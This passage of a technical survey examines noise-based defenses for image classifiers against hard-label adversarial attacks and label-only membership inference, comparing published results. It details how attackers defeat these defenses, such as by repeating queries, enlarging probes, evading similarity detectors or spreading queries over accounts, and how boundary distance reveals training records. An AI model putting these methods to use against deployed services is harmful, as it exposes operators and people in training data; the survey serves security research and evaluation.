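Against all three attacks, a vote over fewer copies gave more protection. The boundary of g does not depend on n, so if the protection came from a shifted boundary, extra copies should not have reduced it. Raising σ mainly lowered accuracy. The noise-trained network at σ = 0.25 was no more accurate or robust than the ordinary one at 0.15, and against RayS it did worse than a ResNet-50 with no smoothing. An operator who wants large certificates needs many copies and a large σ, nearly the opposite of the settings that hindered these attacks.

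The three attacks share only the binary search, and they depend on it to different degrees. HopSkipJump needs an accurate search for its normal estimate. SurFree does not, but it assumes that the boundary is smooth. RayS uses the search to shorten its perturbations but can make progress without an accurate one, and Maho and colleagues give this as the reason the noise hindered it least. They also found that, at points on the boundary of g, normal estimates with and without smoothing agreed well when the attacker's probes had a larger variance than the smoothing noise. They describe no attempt to retune the attacks for a noisy classifier, so their results may overstate how well a vote over few copies works against an attacker who knows about it.

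An earlier test was less favorable to the defense. In 2019, Chen and colleagues used HopSkipJump to attack Cao and Gong's region-based classification, which takes a vote over random points in a cube. This was the defense that had led Chen's group to end the binary search sooner. With 2,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 93% of MNIST digits when the perturbation was limited to a Euclidean distance of 3.0, and on 82% when no pixel could change by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, it did about as well as a white-box attack designed for this type of defense. Against a network trained on adversarial examples, it succeeded on only 11% of digits at the same pixel limit, even with 50,000 queries.

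The two experiments are compatible. A perturbation of length 3.0 changes the 784 pixels of a digit by about 0.11 each, a limit so generous that the success rate does not reflect the somewhat longer perturbations caused by the noise. Chen and colleagues did notice slightly slower progress than on ordinary networks.

### Noise added once per query

If fewer copies give more protection, an operator might drop the vote and use a single-draw classifier. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) argues for this and warns that a majority vote can help the attacker estimate the gradient more accurately. It also finds that the protection depends on the ratio between the operator's noise σ and the size μ of the perturbations the attacker adds to the input to see how the output responds.

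Their analysis concerns attackers who receive confidence scores, but the ratio also matters for hard labels, as a flat boundary shows. Suppose the attacker has found a point exactly on the boundary and sends Gaussian probes around it with standard deviation μ in each coordinate. Only a probe's component perpendicular to the boundary determines its label, and the operator's noise adds an independent component in that direction. The noise therefore changes the labels of a share arctan(σ/μ)/π of the probes, which is 3% if σ is a tenth of μ, 25% if the two are equal, and 47% if σ is ten times μ. To estimate the boundary's normal as accurately as without the noise, the attacker needs 1 + (σ/μ)² times as many probes, or twice as many when σ equals μ and 101 times as many when σ is ten times μ.

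HopSkipJump is vulnerable to this noise because its probes are small. Chen and colleagues chose a probe radius proportional to 1/d, which is tiny for a photograph, so even very weak noise can swamp the probes. An attacker can respond by sending larger ones. In a test by Qin and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a score-based attack called NES almost never failed when the probe size μ and the noise level σ were both 0.01. But larger probes measure the slope over a longer distance, where the network is less nearly linear, so the estimate becomes less accurate. On ImageNet, the failure rate of NES rose from 5.1% to 22.8% when μ went from 0.01 to 0.05.

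Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, tested how little noise is enough to disrupt hard-label attacks. Their Small Noise Defense is a single-draw classifier with σ at 0.01 or 0.001, whereas certificates usually use 0.25 or more. They attacked a ResNet-50 on 250 correctly classified ImageNet images and a smaller residual network on 1,000 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. An attack succeeded if it found a wrong label within a Euclidean distance of 5.0 on ImageNet or 1.0 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the success rates after 20,000 queries on ImageNet and 10,000 on CIFAR-10.

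| Hard-label attack | ImageNet, no noise | σ = 0.001 | σ = 0.01 | CIFAR-10, no noise | σ = 0.001 | σ = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boundary Attack | not tested | not tested | not tested | 84.6% | 61.3% | 20.0% |
| Sign-OPT | 88.0% | 8.0% | 7.2% | 91.2% | 23.4% | 22.8% |
| HopSkipJump | 99.6% | 32.4% | 8.4% | 89.2% | 81.9% | 22.7% |
| GeoDA | 72.0% | 9.2% | 7.6% | 76.5% | 12.2% | 12.4% |

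At σ = 0.01, the noise reduced accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images only from 76.1% to 75.5%. For comparison, Byun and colleagues also tested an adversarially trained network. It was 57.9% accurate, and the same three attacks succeeded against it on 32% to 36% of images.

The noise has such a large effect because the attacker's queries are concentrated near the boundary, where a small change to the input can change the label. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.01 changed the label of about a quarter of the queries sent during attacks, but of only 2% of ordinary test images. The shift in the boundary is too small to explain the effect. At the same σ, the ball of radius 50 in the earlier example would shrink by only 0.15. Some attacks even moved away from their goal. Under Sign-OPT on ImageNet, the average distance from the original image grew from 41 after 5,000 queries to 88 after 20,000, compared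 with a final distance of 2.4 without noise. The high success rate of HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.001 also fits the ratio argument, since its probes are larger relative to the perturbation when an image has fewer dimensions.

An operator can also add the noise inside the network. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) adds it to the values that the intermediate layers compute, and compares this with input noise on CIFAR-10 under a hard-label attack called SignFlip. Under attack, a ResNet-50 still classified 20.5% of images correctly without noise, 82.5% with noise in the layers and 85.5% with noise on the input. For VGG19, an older type of image network, the shares were 6.4%, 76.5% and 86.0%. The noise lowered accuracy on unattacked images by between about 3 and 6 points.

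RayS was again the exception. Nguyen and colleagues report that it was more effective than their score-based attacks, with or without the defenses, although it uses only hard labels. Their analysis may explain why. An attack of this kind records the shortest distance at which any direction has reached the boundary, tests each new direction with one query at that distance, and discards the direction if the label does not change. Noise makes this test unreliable when the new direction is about as good as the best so far, but has little effect when the new one is much better. RayS chooses among a discrete set of directions, so many of its comparisons may be of this easier kind.

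Against a single-draw classifier, a search can underestimate the boundary distance as well as overestimate it. If the noise happens to change the label, the attacker may record a distance shorter than the true one. Such errors matter to an attacker who wants the distance itself and not the altered image.

Noise can make a boundary search fail without removing the adversarial examples. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (Dziedzic and Krishnan, 2020) reports that the Boundary Attack failed against a network with noise before every convolutional layer, and attributes this to a random walk along a boundary that is itself random. But the paper also reports that noise gave almost no robustness against white-box attackers who knew about it, unless the network had been trained with such noise. Similarly, Byun and colleagues found that Small Noise Defense alone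 could not stop an attack that takes its search directions partly from substitute networks. Combining the defense with adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 42.4%.

### Noise only near the boundary

Changing a hard label often takes strong noise, which ruins accuracy if the operator adds it to every query. Aithal and Li (2022), in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, avoid this by adding noise only when the network's highest confidence score is below a threshold θ. They add the noise to the scores, and the classifier then returns the label with the highest noisy score. A well-trained network is usually confident about ordinary images, while a hard-label attacker has to send queries near the boundary, where confidence is low. Chen and colleagues had already identified this reliance on queries near the boundary as a weakness of all decision-based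 attacks, and suggested that an operator could limit such queries or return "unknown" for them.

Aithal and Li tested targeted hard-label attacks on 100 ImageNet images, using noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. At θ = 0.1, the success rate of HopSkipJump fell from 100% to 34% and that of Sign-OPT from 100% to 14%. At θ = 0.3, HopSkipJump, Sign-OPT and the Boundary Attack all failed on every image, and ordinary accuracy fell by between 0.5% and 1.5%, depending on the network. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump still succeeded on 7% of images at θ = 0.7.

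These rates are hard to interpret because they count any image with the target label as a success, however far it is from the original. A targeted attack starts from an image that already has the target label, so an attacker who simply kept that image would score 100%. A rate of zero therefore means that the attack always ended on an image with some other label, and it does not show how close to the original a more careful attacker could have come. For Sign-OPT, Aithal and Li also reported a success rate that counts only perturbations below a given size, and this rate fell as they raised θ or the noise.

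None of these tests of voted, single-draw or boundary-only noise used PopSkipJump, the 2021 version of HopSkipJump for classifiers that give random answers.

### Attackers who receive scores

Results for score-based attacks do not carry over to hard labels, because a score changes gradually and gives the attacker information even far from the boundary. On ImageNet, Small Noise Defense at σ = 0.01 reduced the success rates of three score-based attacks after 20,000 queries from 74–98% to 10–16%. Qin and colleagues obtained much higher rates at twice the noise scale by tuning the attacks, including the size of the probes and the number of repeated queries. Square, which changes random square patches of the image, succeeded on about 90% of ImageNet images, and NES on about 75%. Qin and colleagues argue that earlier work overestimated the effect of small noise by not considering larger probes.

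The type of network also matters. Nguyen and colleagues ran Square for 10,000 queries on ImageNet, which reduced the unprotected networks' accuracy to 0%. With noise in the layers, accuracy under attack was 22% for VGG19 and 69% for DeiT, a transformer. With input noise, it was 18% and 67%. Noise in the layers therefore did slightly better against Square, whereas input noise had done better against SignFlip.

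In the most recent of these comparisons, *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) tested several defenses with only 1,000 queries per image. On CIFAR-10, input noise at σ = 0.01 reduced one attack's success rate from 83% to 12%, but it reduced the success rate of a version of Square only from 99% to 81%. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, Square succeeded on 84% of images against both input noise and their version of Boundary Defense.

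Javeri and colleagues propose replacing the noise with calculated changes to the scores that mislead the attacker about the gradient. Their method always preserves the top label, so a hard-label attacker would receive the same answers as without it. Nguyen and colleagues had tested an earlier defense that also alters scores and keeps the label. Under the SignFlip attack, a ResNet-50 with this defense had 20.4% accuracy, compared with 20.5% for the unprotected network.

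Evaluations of new hard-label attacks may not include noise as a defense. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) tests its attack against adversarially trained networks and against Blacklight, which detects attackers by the similarity of their queries. To evade Blacklight, the attacker adds Gaussian noise to the search direction, making successive queries less similar.

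## Can an attacker average the noise away?

An attacker who receives unreliable labels can send the same query many times and keep the most common answer. If the operator draws fresh noise for each query, enough repeats reveal the label of the ideal smoothed classifier g at any point that is not exactly on its boundary. So the noise can increase the number of queries needed to find the boundary, but it cannot hide the boundary indefinitely.

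### The cost of repeating a query

At one point in the two-dimensional example, a single-draw classifier returns label A with probability 0.55. Among N answers, the expected number of A's is 0.55N, with a standard deviation of √(0.2475N). To misjudge the majority label only 1% of the time, the attacker needs enough answers to put the expected number 2.33 standard deviations above N/2. By the normal approximation, this takes

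N = 2.33² × 0.2475 / 0.05² ≈ 540

The 0.05 in the denominator is the margin, the amount by which the more likely label's probability exceeds one half. The number of answers the attacker needs is proportional to the inverse square of the margin. At a probability of 0.51 the attacker needs about 13,500 answers, and at 0.501 about 1.35 million.

The margin shrinks as the search approaches the boundary. If the boundary is flat, a point at a small distance t from it has a margin of about 0.4t/σ, so the attacker needs about 8.5(σ/t)² answers to learn which side the point is on. By default, HopSkipJump searches an MNIST segment of length 3 to a precision of 0.00014. With σ at 0.25, a single query that close to the boundary would need about 28 million repeats, so a practical attack has to accept less precision.

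When the defender takes a vote over noisy copies, the attacker needs fewer queries. With 101 copies per query, the voted classifier returns A at the same point 84% of the time, and nine answers are enough to bring the attacker's error down to 1%. The operator's network processes 909 copies, but the attacker sends 9 queries instead of 540. In general, a vote over n copies multiplies a small margin by about 0.8√n and divides the number of repeats the attacker needs by about 0.64n. This fits the observation by Maho and colleagues that fewer copies gave more protection.

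Byun and colleagues tested whether repeating queries defeats their single-draw defense on CIFAR-10, with σ at 0.01. They ran HopSkipJump, sending each query 5, 10 or 20 times and taking the most common label. Without noise, the attack succeeds on 89.2% of images within 10,000 queries.

| Total queries | No repeats | 5 repeats | 10 repeats | 20 repeats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 22.7% | 18.2% | not tested | not tested |
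| 50,000 | 29.0% | 29.3% | 27.3% | not tested |
| 100,000 | 30.1% | not tested | 34.9% | 34.0% |
| 200,000 | 31.0% | not tested | not tested | 46.6% |

Repetition makes the attack less effective at 10,000 total queries but more effective at 100,000. Without repeats, the attack had almost stopped improving, while with 20 repeats it was still improving quickly. Byun and colleagues conclude that repetition is of limited use because it does worse for the same number of queries, but that reason does not hold at 100,000 queries.

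They also argue that averaging does not recover the base classifier f, because the average output of a nonlinear function over noisy inputs differs from its output at the original input. For example, the squared length of a vector is 0 at the origin, but its average over noisy copies of the origin is dσ². This matters little to an attacker, who needs the boundary of g because the service answers with noise. Repeating queries recovers that boundary.

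### How PopSkipJump spends its queries

Repeating every query the same number of times wastes queries, since a point far from the boundary needs only one answer while a point near it may need thousands. PopSkipJump, the attack by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, keeps HopSkipJump's cycle of searching for the boundary, estimating its normal and taking a step, but adjusts the number of queries to the noise it observes.

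It begins with a model of the noise. On the segment between a wrong-label point (x = 0) and the original image (x = 1), the attack assumes that the classifier returns the original label with probability

p(x) = ε + (1 − 2ε) · S(s(x − z)), where S(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−4u))

This is an S-shaped curve centered at the boundary's position, z. Its steepness is s, and ε is the rate of random label flips that occur even far from the boundary. A deterministic classifier has infinite s and zero ε. For Gaussian input noise and a flat boundary, the true curve is Φ, which differs from the best-matching S by at most two percentage points. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues plotted the actual probabilities for a number of images and found this shape for almost all of them.

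The search then estimates z, s and ε together. It starts with a grid of possible values, including 101 positions for the boundary on MNIST and 301 on CIFAR-10, and treats them all as equally likely. Before each query, the program calculates which point on the segment would give the most informative answer about the three values. It then queries that point and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. A wrong answer only lowers the true position's probability for a while, whereas in ordinary binary search it would rule that position out.

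The theory of noisy binary search suggests that this saves a modest number of queries. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) studies a search among n positions for one where the probability of a given answer is within a tolerance m of a target such as one half. The number of queries must grow as (log n)/m², whatever the method. Plain repetition needs only slightly more, and two earlier algorithms that were better in theory would beat it only for n above roughly 10 to the power 10¹¹. For a billion positions and a tolerance of 0.1, repetition used 2.3 times as many queries as Gretta and Price's Bayesian algorithm.

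Most of PopSkipJump's queries go into the next operation, estimating the boundary's normal direction, which takes at least a hundred times as many as the search. The attack measures the quality of an estimate by the cosine of its angle to the true normal, which is 1 for a perfect estimate. With n probes in d dimensions, the expected cosine C is approximately

C ≈ 1/√(1 + (d − 1)/(nα²))

and solving for n gives

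n ≈ C²/(1 − C²) × (d − 1)/α²

Here α measures how much one probe's label reveals about the direction across the boundary. It falls when labels are noisy or when the search stops too far from the boundary. If the boundary is sharp, labels flip at random with probability ε, and probes are centered exactly on the boundary, then α is (1 − 2ε)√(2/π).

HopSkipJump uses 100 probes in its first round. On MNIST, where d is 784, the formula gives a cosine of 0.27 without noise, so a typical estimate is 74 degrees away from the true normal. The attack works because even a poor estimate points slightly toward the wrong-label region, and PopSkipJump only has to match this accuracy when labels are noisy. Since n is proportional to 1/α², the number of probes required grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)². With 5% flips the attacker needs 123 probes instead of 100, and with 10% flips 156. The factor becomes large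 only when labels are close to random, reaching 25 at 40% flips.

The same formula determines when the attack stops searching. A better estimate of z moves the probes closer to the boundary, so fewer are needed. Every ten queries or so, the program recalculates n from its current estimates. The search ends when n has changed by no more than ten, because another ten search queries would probably save fewer than ten probes.

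PopSkipJump also sends much larger probes, which noise disturbs less. On MNIST, HopSkipJump's probe radius is 1/784 of the distance to the original image, while PopSkipJump's is 28% of that distance, about 220 times as large. This hardly changed the quality of the attack in tests on deterministic networks. The larger probes may be PopSkipJump's most important change, because when Simon-Gabriel and colleagues gave them to a version of HopSkipJump that repeats its queries, it improved greatly, though it still needed more queries than PopSkipJump. By contrast, multiplying HopSkipJump's number of probes by up to five made little difference to the distance it reached for a given total of queries. They conclude that the sample-size formula is not essential to the attack's success.

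### What PopSkipJump achieved

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran the attack on 500 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the simplest test, on MNIST, the classifier replaced a fixed share of its labels with other labels chosen at random. The table gives the median boundary distance that each attack found, divided by √d, with the median number of queries in parentheses.

| Attack | No flips | 5% flips | 10% flips |
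| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HopSkipJump | 0.006 (12,844) | 0.022 (13,333) | 0.036 (13,108) |
| HopSkipJump, every query sent three times | 0.005 (38,532) | 0.007 (42,009) | 0.013 (40,813) |
| PopSkipJump | 0.006 (14,270) | 0.006 (17,856) | 0.006 (17,931) |

The older Boundary Attack did worst. With 5% flips its median distance grew about 34-fold, and sending each query three times did not help.

With 5% flips, PopSkipJump used 1.25 times as many queries as with none, close to the predicted 1.23. With 10% flips, it used 1.26 times as many, well below the predicted 1.56. One reason may be that the search allowed for just two noise levels, so it probably could not distinguish 5% from 10%. The flips also had less effect than the formula assumes, because changing one wrong digit to another makes no difference to an untargeted attack.

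The main experiments used four kinds of randomness. The classifier sampled its label in proportion to its confidence, switched off random parts of the network (dropout), added Gaussian noise to the input, or randomly cropped and resized the image. After 32 rounds, PopSkipJump's median distance was nearly the same for every kind and level of noise, and about the same as HopSkipJump's on the same network without noise. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that the randomized defenses offer "almost no extra robustness" against hard-label attacks.

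However, an attack could need a million queries for one image when the noise was strong. According to the paper, the feasibility of such attacks depends greatly on the noise level.

The Gaussian version classified a single noisy copy of each input, without the majority vote of randomized smoothing. A vote should reduce the number of probes the attacker needs. If the operator's noise is 100 times as large as the attacker's probes, classifying a single copy raises the number of probes about 10,000-fold. With a vote over 101 copies, the label probability changes about eight times as steeply at the boundary, so the increase is only about 160-fold.

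### Why two experiments disagree

Maho and colleagues found that noise hindered all three of their attacks at least somewhat, while Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that it gave almost no protection. Maho and colleagues used standard attacks and reported no retuning for noise, whereas Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used PopSkipJump, which was built for it. Maho and colleagues also allowed only 2,000 queries per image, while PopSkipJump used a median of 14,270 even without noise. HopSkipJump can complete about eight rounds on an ImageNet photograph with 2,000 queries. If noise raised the number of queries needed tenfold, it could complete only one round within the same limit.

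The two groups also measured distance differently. Maho and colleagues required the attack to find an image for which the classifier mislabeled a chosen share of noisy copies. PopSkipJump can return a point slightly on the wrong side of the boundary, where the classifier still favors the original label. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore scored it by moving each point along the line from the original image until it reached the boundary of g, using the true label probabilities, which an attacker does not have. This credits the attack with finding a good direction even if its final image fails.

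The noise makes little difference to an attacker who wants a working adversarial image. Half a noise scale beyond a flat boundary, 69% of the model's answers are already wrong, and about 30 repeated queries are enough to confirm that the image is adversarial with a 1% error rate. An attacker who wants the exact distance can't accept a slightly longer perturbation in this way, because it would change the measurement.

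Together, the results suggest that noise increases the number of queries an attacker needs far more than it increases the final distance. Noise strong enough to protect an image from an attacker limited to 2,000 queries may do nothing to stop one who can make many more. Neither group tested PopSkipJump on ImageNet or against a voted classifier, so the number of queries it would need in those settings is still an estimate.

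### Attackers who add their own noise

A later hard-label attack uses randomness instead of averaging it out. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples*, search for a distribution of adversarial images rather than a single one. The attacker adds Gaussian noise to a candidate image, sends 50 noisy copies to the classifier, and computes a lower bound on the share it gets wrong. This uses randomized smoothing's certification procedure to certify misclassification instead of robustness. The attacker then moves the center of the distribution toward the original image while the bound stays above a chosen level, 10% by default, and finally draws images from the distribution.

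The operator's input noise adds to the attacker's own noise, so the attack needs no special adjustment for it. With noise of standard deviation 0.02 on every query, the average success rate of existing attacks fell from 92% to 30% on CIFAR-10 and from 69% to 25% on ImageNet. Under the same noise, the new attack's success rate was 93% on CIFAR-10 and 99% on ImageNet, and it needed slightly fewer queries and slightly smaller perturbations than without the defense.

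One version of the attack takes its starting point from a separate network the attacker already has. On a ResNet-18 for ImageNet, this version reduced accuracy from 67% to 1.7% with an average of 154 queries, whereas HopSkipJump left accuracy at 56% or more. Another version, which starts from a random image and uses binary search, needed 603 queries.

These attacks succeed quickly partly because they allow large perturbations. The average Euclidean length was 14 for the first version and 32 for the second, of which the attacker's own noise accounts for about 9.7. Byun and colleagues set a limit of 5 on the same dataset. The comparison also used only 1,000 queries per ImageNet image and did not include PopSkipJump. Hong and colleagues show that input noise does not stop an attacker from causing errors with few queries, but the attacker's noise is so large that it is poorly suited to measuring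 the distance to the boundary.

### Noise that stays the same

An operator can make it useless to repeat an identical query by always returning the same answer to it. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, argue for this because fresh noise on each query gives an attacker many chances. If a voted classifier labels an altered image correctly 84% of the time, an attacker who needs only one error has a more than 80% chance of getting it within ten attempts.

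A fixed version of smoothing uses the same set of noise patterns for every input. In tests on CIFAR-10, ordinary smoothing became less robust than the fixed version as the number of attempts grew, even with 100 noisy copies per vote. Against a white-box attack, the two were about equally robust with five or more copies per vote, which suggests that the protection there came from averaging over nearby points, not from unpredictable noise.

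Fixed noise, which reuses one set of patterns for all inputs, has its own drawbacks. If the attacker knows the patterns, they are no longer a random sample from the attacker's point of view, and the certificate no longer holds. Fixed noise also makes the classifier deterministic, which removes the inconsistent answers that hindered boundary searches and lets HopSkipJump's binary search work as designed.

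The alternative is to derive the noise from the input, so that a repeated query gets the same answer but a slightly different query gets new noise. *MemGuard* (2019), a defense against membership inference that alters confidence scores, does this by seeding its random number generator with a hash of the query. *ADS-C* (2026), a defense against copying a model through its answers, also makes its changes a fixed function of the input, so some inputs always get the wrong label. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) rejects a randomized version of its score-based defense because an attacker could repeat a query until two different answers appeared.

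If the noise is seeded by the input, resending the same image returns the same answer, but an attacker can get new noise by changing the image slightly. There are 306,936 ways to pick two pixels of an MNIST digit and raise each by one intensity step, and every resulting image is within 0.006 of the original. At σ = 0.25, a change that small shifts the label probability by less than one percentage point, so each image gives the attacker an almost equivalent answer with new noise. The probes that PopSkipJump uses to estimate the normal already differ from one another, so each gets new noise without further changes. Seeded noise should therefore protect against an attacker who resends one image in the hope of an error, but add little protection against a boundary search adapted to it.

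### Limits on queries

If averaging is possible but takes many queries, the operator can limit how many each user sends, so that every repeated query leaves the attacker fewer for other points. *CREDIT* (2026) measured this trade-off for model extraction. Under a fixed budget, sending each query twice halved the number of distinct inputs, and the copied model's accuracy fell from 73% to 51%. Byun and colleagues saw the same effect in their boundary search, where five repeats lowered the success rate at 10,000 queries.

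Operators can also check whether a user is sending many similar images, as a boundary search does. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and Hooda, 2023) adapted six common attacks to avoid such detection and raised their success rate on several datasets from almost 0% to almost 100%. The attack by Hong and colleagues, which adds its own noise, also evaded the Blacklight detector in every test.

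A cap on the number of queries can work without recognizing an attack, but only if the operator can tell users apart. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that an attacker with several accounts can bypass defenses that track each account separately. It also says that similarity checks may flag harmless users, such as someone submitting consecutive frames from a security camera. With a cap of 10,000 queries per account, an attack that uses a million queries for one image would need 100 accounts, while PopSkipJump's attack on the MNIST classifier with 10% flips would need two.

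## How does boundary distance reveal training data?

An overfitted model is more confident about its training records than about new ones. An operator can hide the confidence scores by returning only hard labels, but an attacker can still measure how far a record lies from the decision boundary. This distance often carries nearly the same information as the scores.

### Distance as a substitute for confidence

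In logistic regression the two quantities are equivalent. This simple two-class model computes wᵀx + b and converts it into a probability p for the first class:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(wᵀx + b)))

Solving for wᵀx + b gives ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of the first class. The boundary is where p is one half and the log-odds are zero. For a point on the first-class side,

distance = ln(p/(1 − p)) / ‖w‖

If ‖w‖ is 2, a record with 90% confidence lies 1.10 from the boundary, and one with 99% confidence lies 2.30 away. Since ‖w‖ is the same for every record, sorting records by distance gives the same order as sorting them by confidence, and any threshold on distance is equivalent to a threshold on confidence, and vice versa.

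The same model shows why training records end up farther from the boundary. One training step on a first-class record x adds cx to w and c to b, where c is a small positive number. This changes the log-odds of any point z by c(xᵀz + 1). Among points as long as x, the increase is largest at x itself, so the step moves x away from the boundary relative to similar records that the model never saw. The effect of any one record is small in a large training set, where many other records move w in other directions, but it can be large in a small set that the model goes through many times.

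Deep networks have curved boundaries, so the formula is not exact for them. Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected it to hold approximately, because a network is often close to linear near the data. They tested this by comparing attacks that use confidence scores with attacks that use only labels.

### Two ways to measure the distance

Their first attack measures the distance with HopSkipJump and compares it with a threshold. A record the model misclassifies gets a distance of zero. To choose the threshold, the attacker trains a shadow model on similar data to imitate the target. The attacker knows which records the shadow model was trained on, so can pick the threshold that best separates them from the rest. The attack also assumes the attacker knows each record's true label.

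The second attack, noise robustness, needs no boundary search. The attacker makes many copies of the record, adds Gaussian noise to each, and counts how many the model labels correctly. If the boundary is flat and the record lies at a distance D on the correct side, each copy keeps its label with probability Φ(D/σ), where σ is the scale of the attacker's noise. If 84% of the copies keep their label, the estimate of D is therefore one σ. With 300 copies, this estimate is typically off by about 9% of σ.

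A smoothed classifier uses this same probability. The operator counts the labels given to noisy copies of a record to choose an answer or certify a radius, and the attacker counts them to infer whether the record was in the training data. A classifier that takes a vote reveals only the winning label, but one that labels a single noisy copy per query lets an attacker obtain the count by sending the unaltered record repeatedly.

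The table shows the attack success rates that Choquette-Choo and colleagues measured on undefended models. The Texas dataset contains hospital records, Purchase contains shopping histories, Location contains places people visited, and Adult contains census data.

| Dataset | Training records | Gap attack | Attack with confidence scores | Attack with labels only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | 30,000 | 83.5% | 88.1% | 88.0% (distance) |
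| MNIST | 1,000 | 53.2% | 55.7% | 57.8% (distance) |
| Texas | 10,000 | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% (noise robustness) |
| Purchase | 10,000 | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% (noise robustness) |
| Location | 1,600 | 72.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% (noise robustness) |
| Adult | 10,000 | 58.7% | 59.9% | 58.7% (noise robustness) |

Hiding the scores gave little or no protection on any of these datasets. Using the distance improves on the gap attack by 20 percentage points on Purchase, 4.5 on CIFAR-100, and nothing on Adult. The gain on CIFAR-100 is small because the model overfits so badly that correctness alone identifies most members.

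The noise-robustness results in the table took 10,000 queries per record, but the attack can work with far fewer. On a CIFAR-10 model trained on 2,500 images, noise robustness was the best label-only attack for budgets below 300 queries. With larger budgets, the HopSkipJump distance was more precise, and at about 2,500 queries it matched the attack that uses confidence scores. Choquette-Choo and colleagues estimated that this many queries would cost about 25 cents.

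In *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, Li and Zhang compared the boundary distances of members and non-members. They trained networks on smaller and smaller sets of images to increase overfitting. For the most overfitted CIFAR-10 network, trained on 100 images, changing a member's label with HopSkipJump took an average perturbation of 1.08, compared with 0.11 for a non-member's.

Misclassified records account for part of this difference, since Li and Zhang's algorithm also gives them a distance of zero. The gap attack has an AUC of 0.815 on this network, which implies that training accuracy is 63 percentage points higher than test accuracy. If the network classifies all of its training images correctly, about 63% of non-members have a distance of zero and the rest average about 0.3. Members are still more than three times as far from the boundary as those correctly classified non-members.

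Li and Zhang also argue that an operator could not stop the attack by limiting queries, because its AUC was already 0.82 on CIFAR-10 and 0.93 on CIFAR-100 after only 131 queries. The CIFAR-10 figure is weak evidence, since it exceeds the gap attack's AUC by less than 0.01. The estimated distance was still far from accurate after 131 queries, and the AUC did not level off until about 2,500.

A later variant, *Privacy Leaks by Adversaries* (2025), replaces the distance with the number of iterations HopSkipJump needs to produce an adversarial image. It reports accuracy about 2.8% higher than the distance attack for one CIFAR-10 network.

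### Why masking the scores failed

Choquette-Choo and colleagues use the term confidence masking for defenses that disguise the scores but leave the labels almost unchanged. MemGuard, the clearest example, adds noise to the scores to mislead a membership attack, but keeps the top label the same. The decision boundary and every record's distance from it are therefore unchanged.

In their tests, MemGuard reduced the success rate of the score-based attack on Purchase to 50%, the same as guessing, while the noise-robustness attack still succeeded 87.4% of the time. Li and Zhang found the same pattern on a CIFAR-10 network trained on 1,500 images. MemGuard cut the AUC of a score-based attack from 0.87 to 0.52, but the distance attack's AUC stayed at 0.87.

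MemGuard had looked effective because its developers tested it against attacks tuned on undefended models. Anyone who receives confidence scores also receives the label, and can use the gap attack, which reaches 67.1% accuracy on Purchase. MemGuard can therefore reduce a score-based attack to 50% accuracy without removing the information that the attack was meant to find. Choquette-Choo and colleagues recommend comparing score-based attacks with the gap attack. If a score-based attack does much worse, the defense is probably masking the information.

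This argument does not settle the case of randomized smoothing, which can change labels and move the boundary.

### Defenses that reduced the leak

Choquette-Choo and colleagues also tested defenses that act during training, using CIFAR-10 models trained on 2,500 images. Only two consistently reduced membership inference: strong L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights, and differentially private training, which limits each record's influence on the training steps and adds noise to them. With most other methods, even the gap attack reached 60% or more. These two defenses also protected outliers, unusual records that the attacks otherwise identified more precisely than average ones.

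Both defenses substantially reduce accuracy. Differentially private training matched the accuracy of an undefended model only when the privacy parameter ε exceeded 100. The guarantee allows one record to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^ε, so it is almost meaningless at that level. The best compromise was to take a network already trained on other, non-private data and then apply differentially private training. Li and Zhang likewise found that strong regularization or strong training noise reduced the leak but substantially lowered accuracy.

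### Comparing a record with its own baseline

A single distance threshold for all records misidentifies many non-members as members, because some non-members are easy to classify and lie far from the boundary. *OSLO* found that when the HopSkipJump attack labeled only the farthest 4.4% of CIFAR-10 records as members, 39% of them were non-members. *XposedMIA* (2026), which obtains distances from tools that explain a model's predictions, notes that non-members can even be farther away than members. Its attacker first uses a small set of records with known membership to learn which group tends to be farther away.

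Xu and Tan, in *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance*, argue that earlier evaluations hid this weakness by including misclassified records. The distance attack assigns those records a distance of zero and so classifies them as non-members, just as the gap attack does. On a CIFAR-10 network trained on 5,000 images, the distance attack had an AUC of 0.82 on an ordinary test set and 0.73 on one with only correctly classified records.

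An attacker can account for how easy a record is to classify by estimating how far it would be from the boundary if the model had never seen it. The attacker shifts the image by one pixel in each of four directions and measures the distances of the shifted copies, which were presumably not in the training data. The membership score is the original's distance minus the average distance of the copies. An easy non-member is far from the boundary, but so are its copies, so its score stays low.

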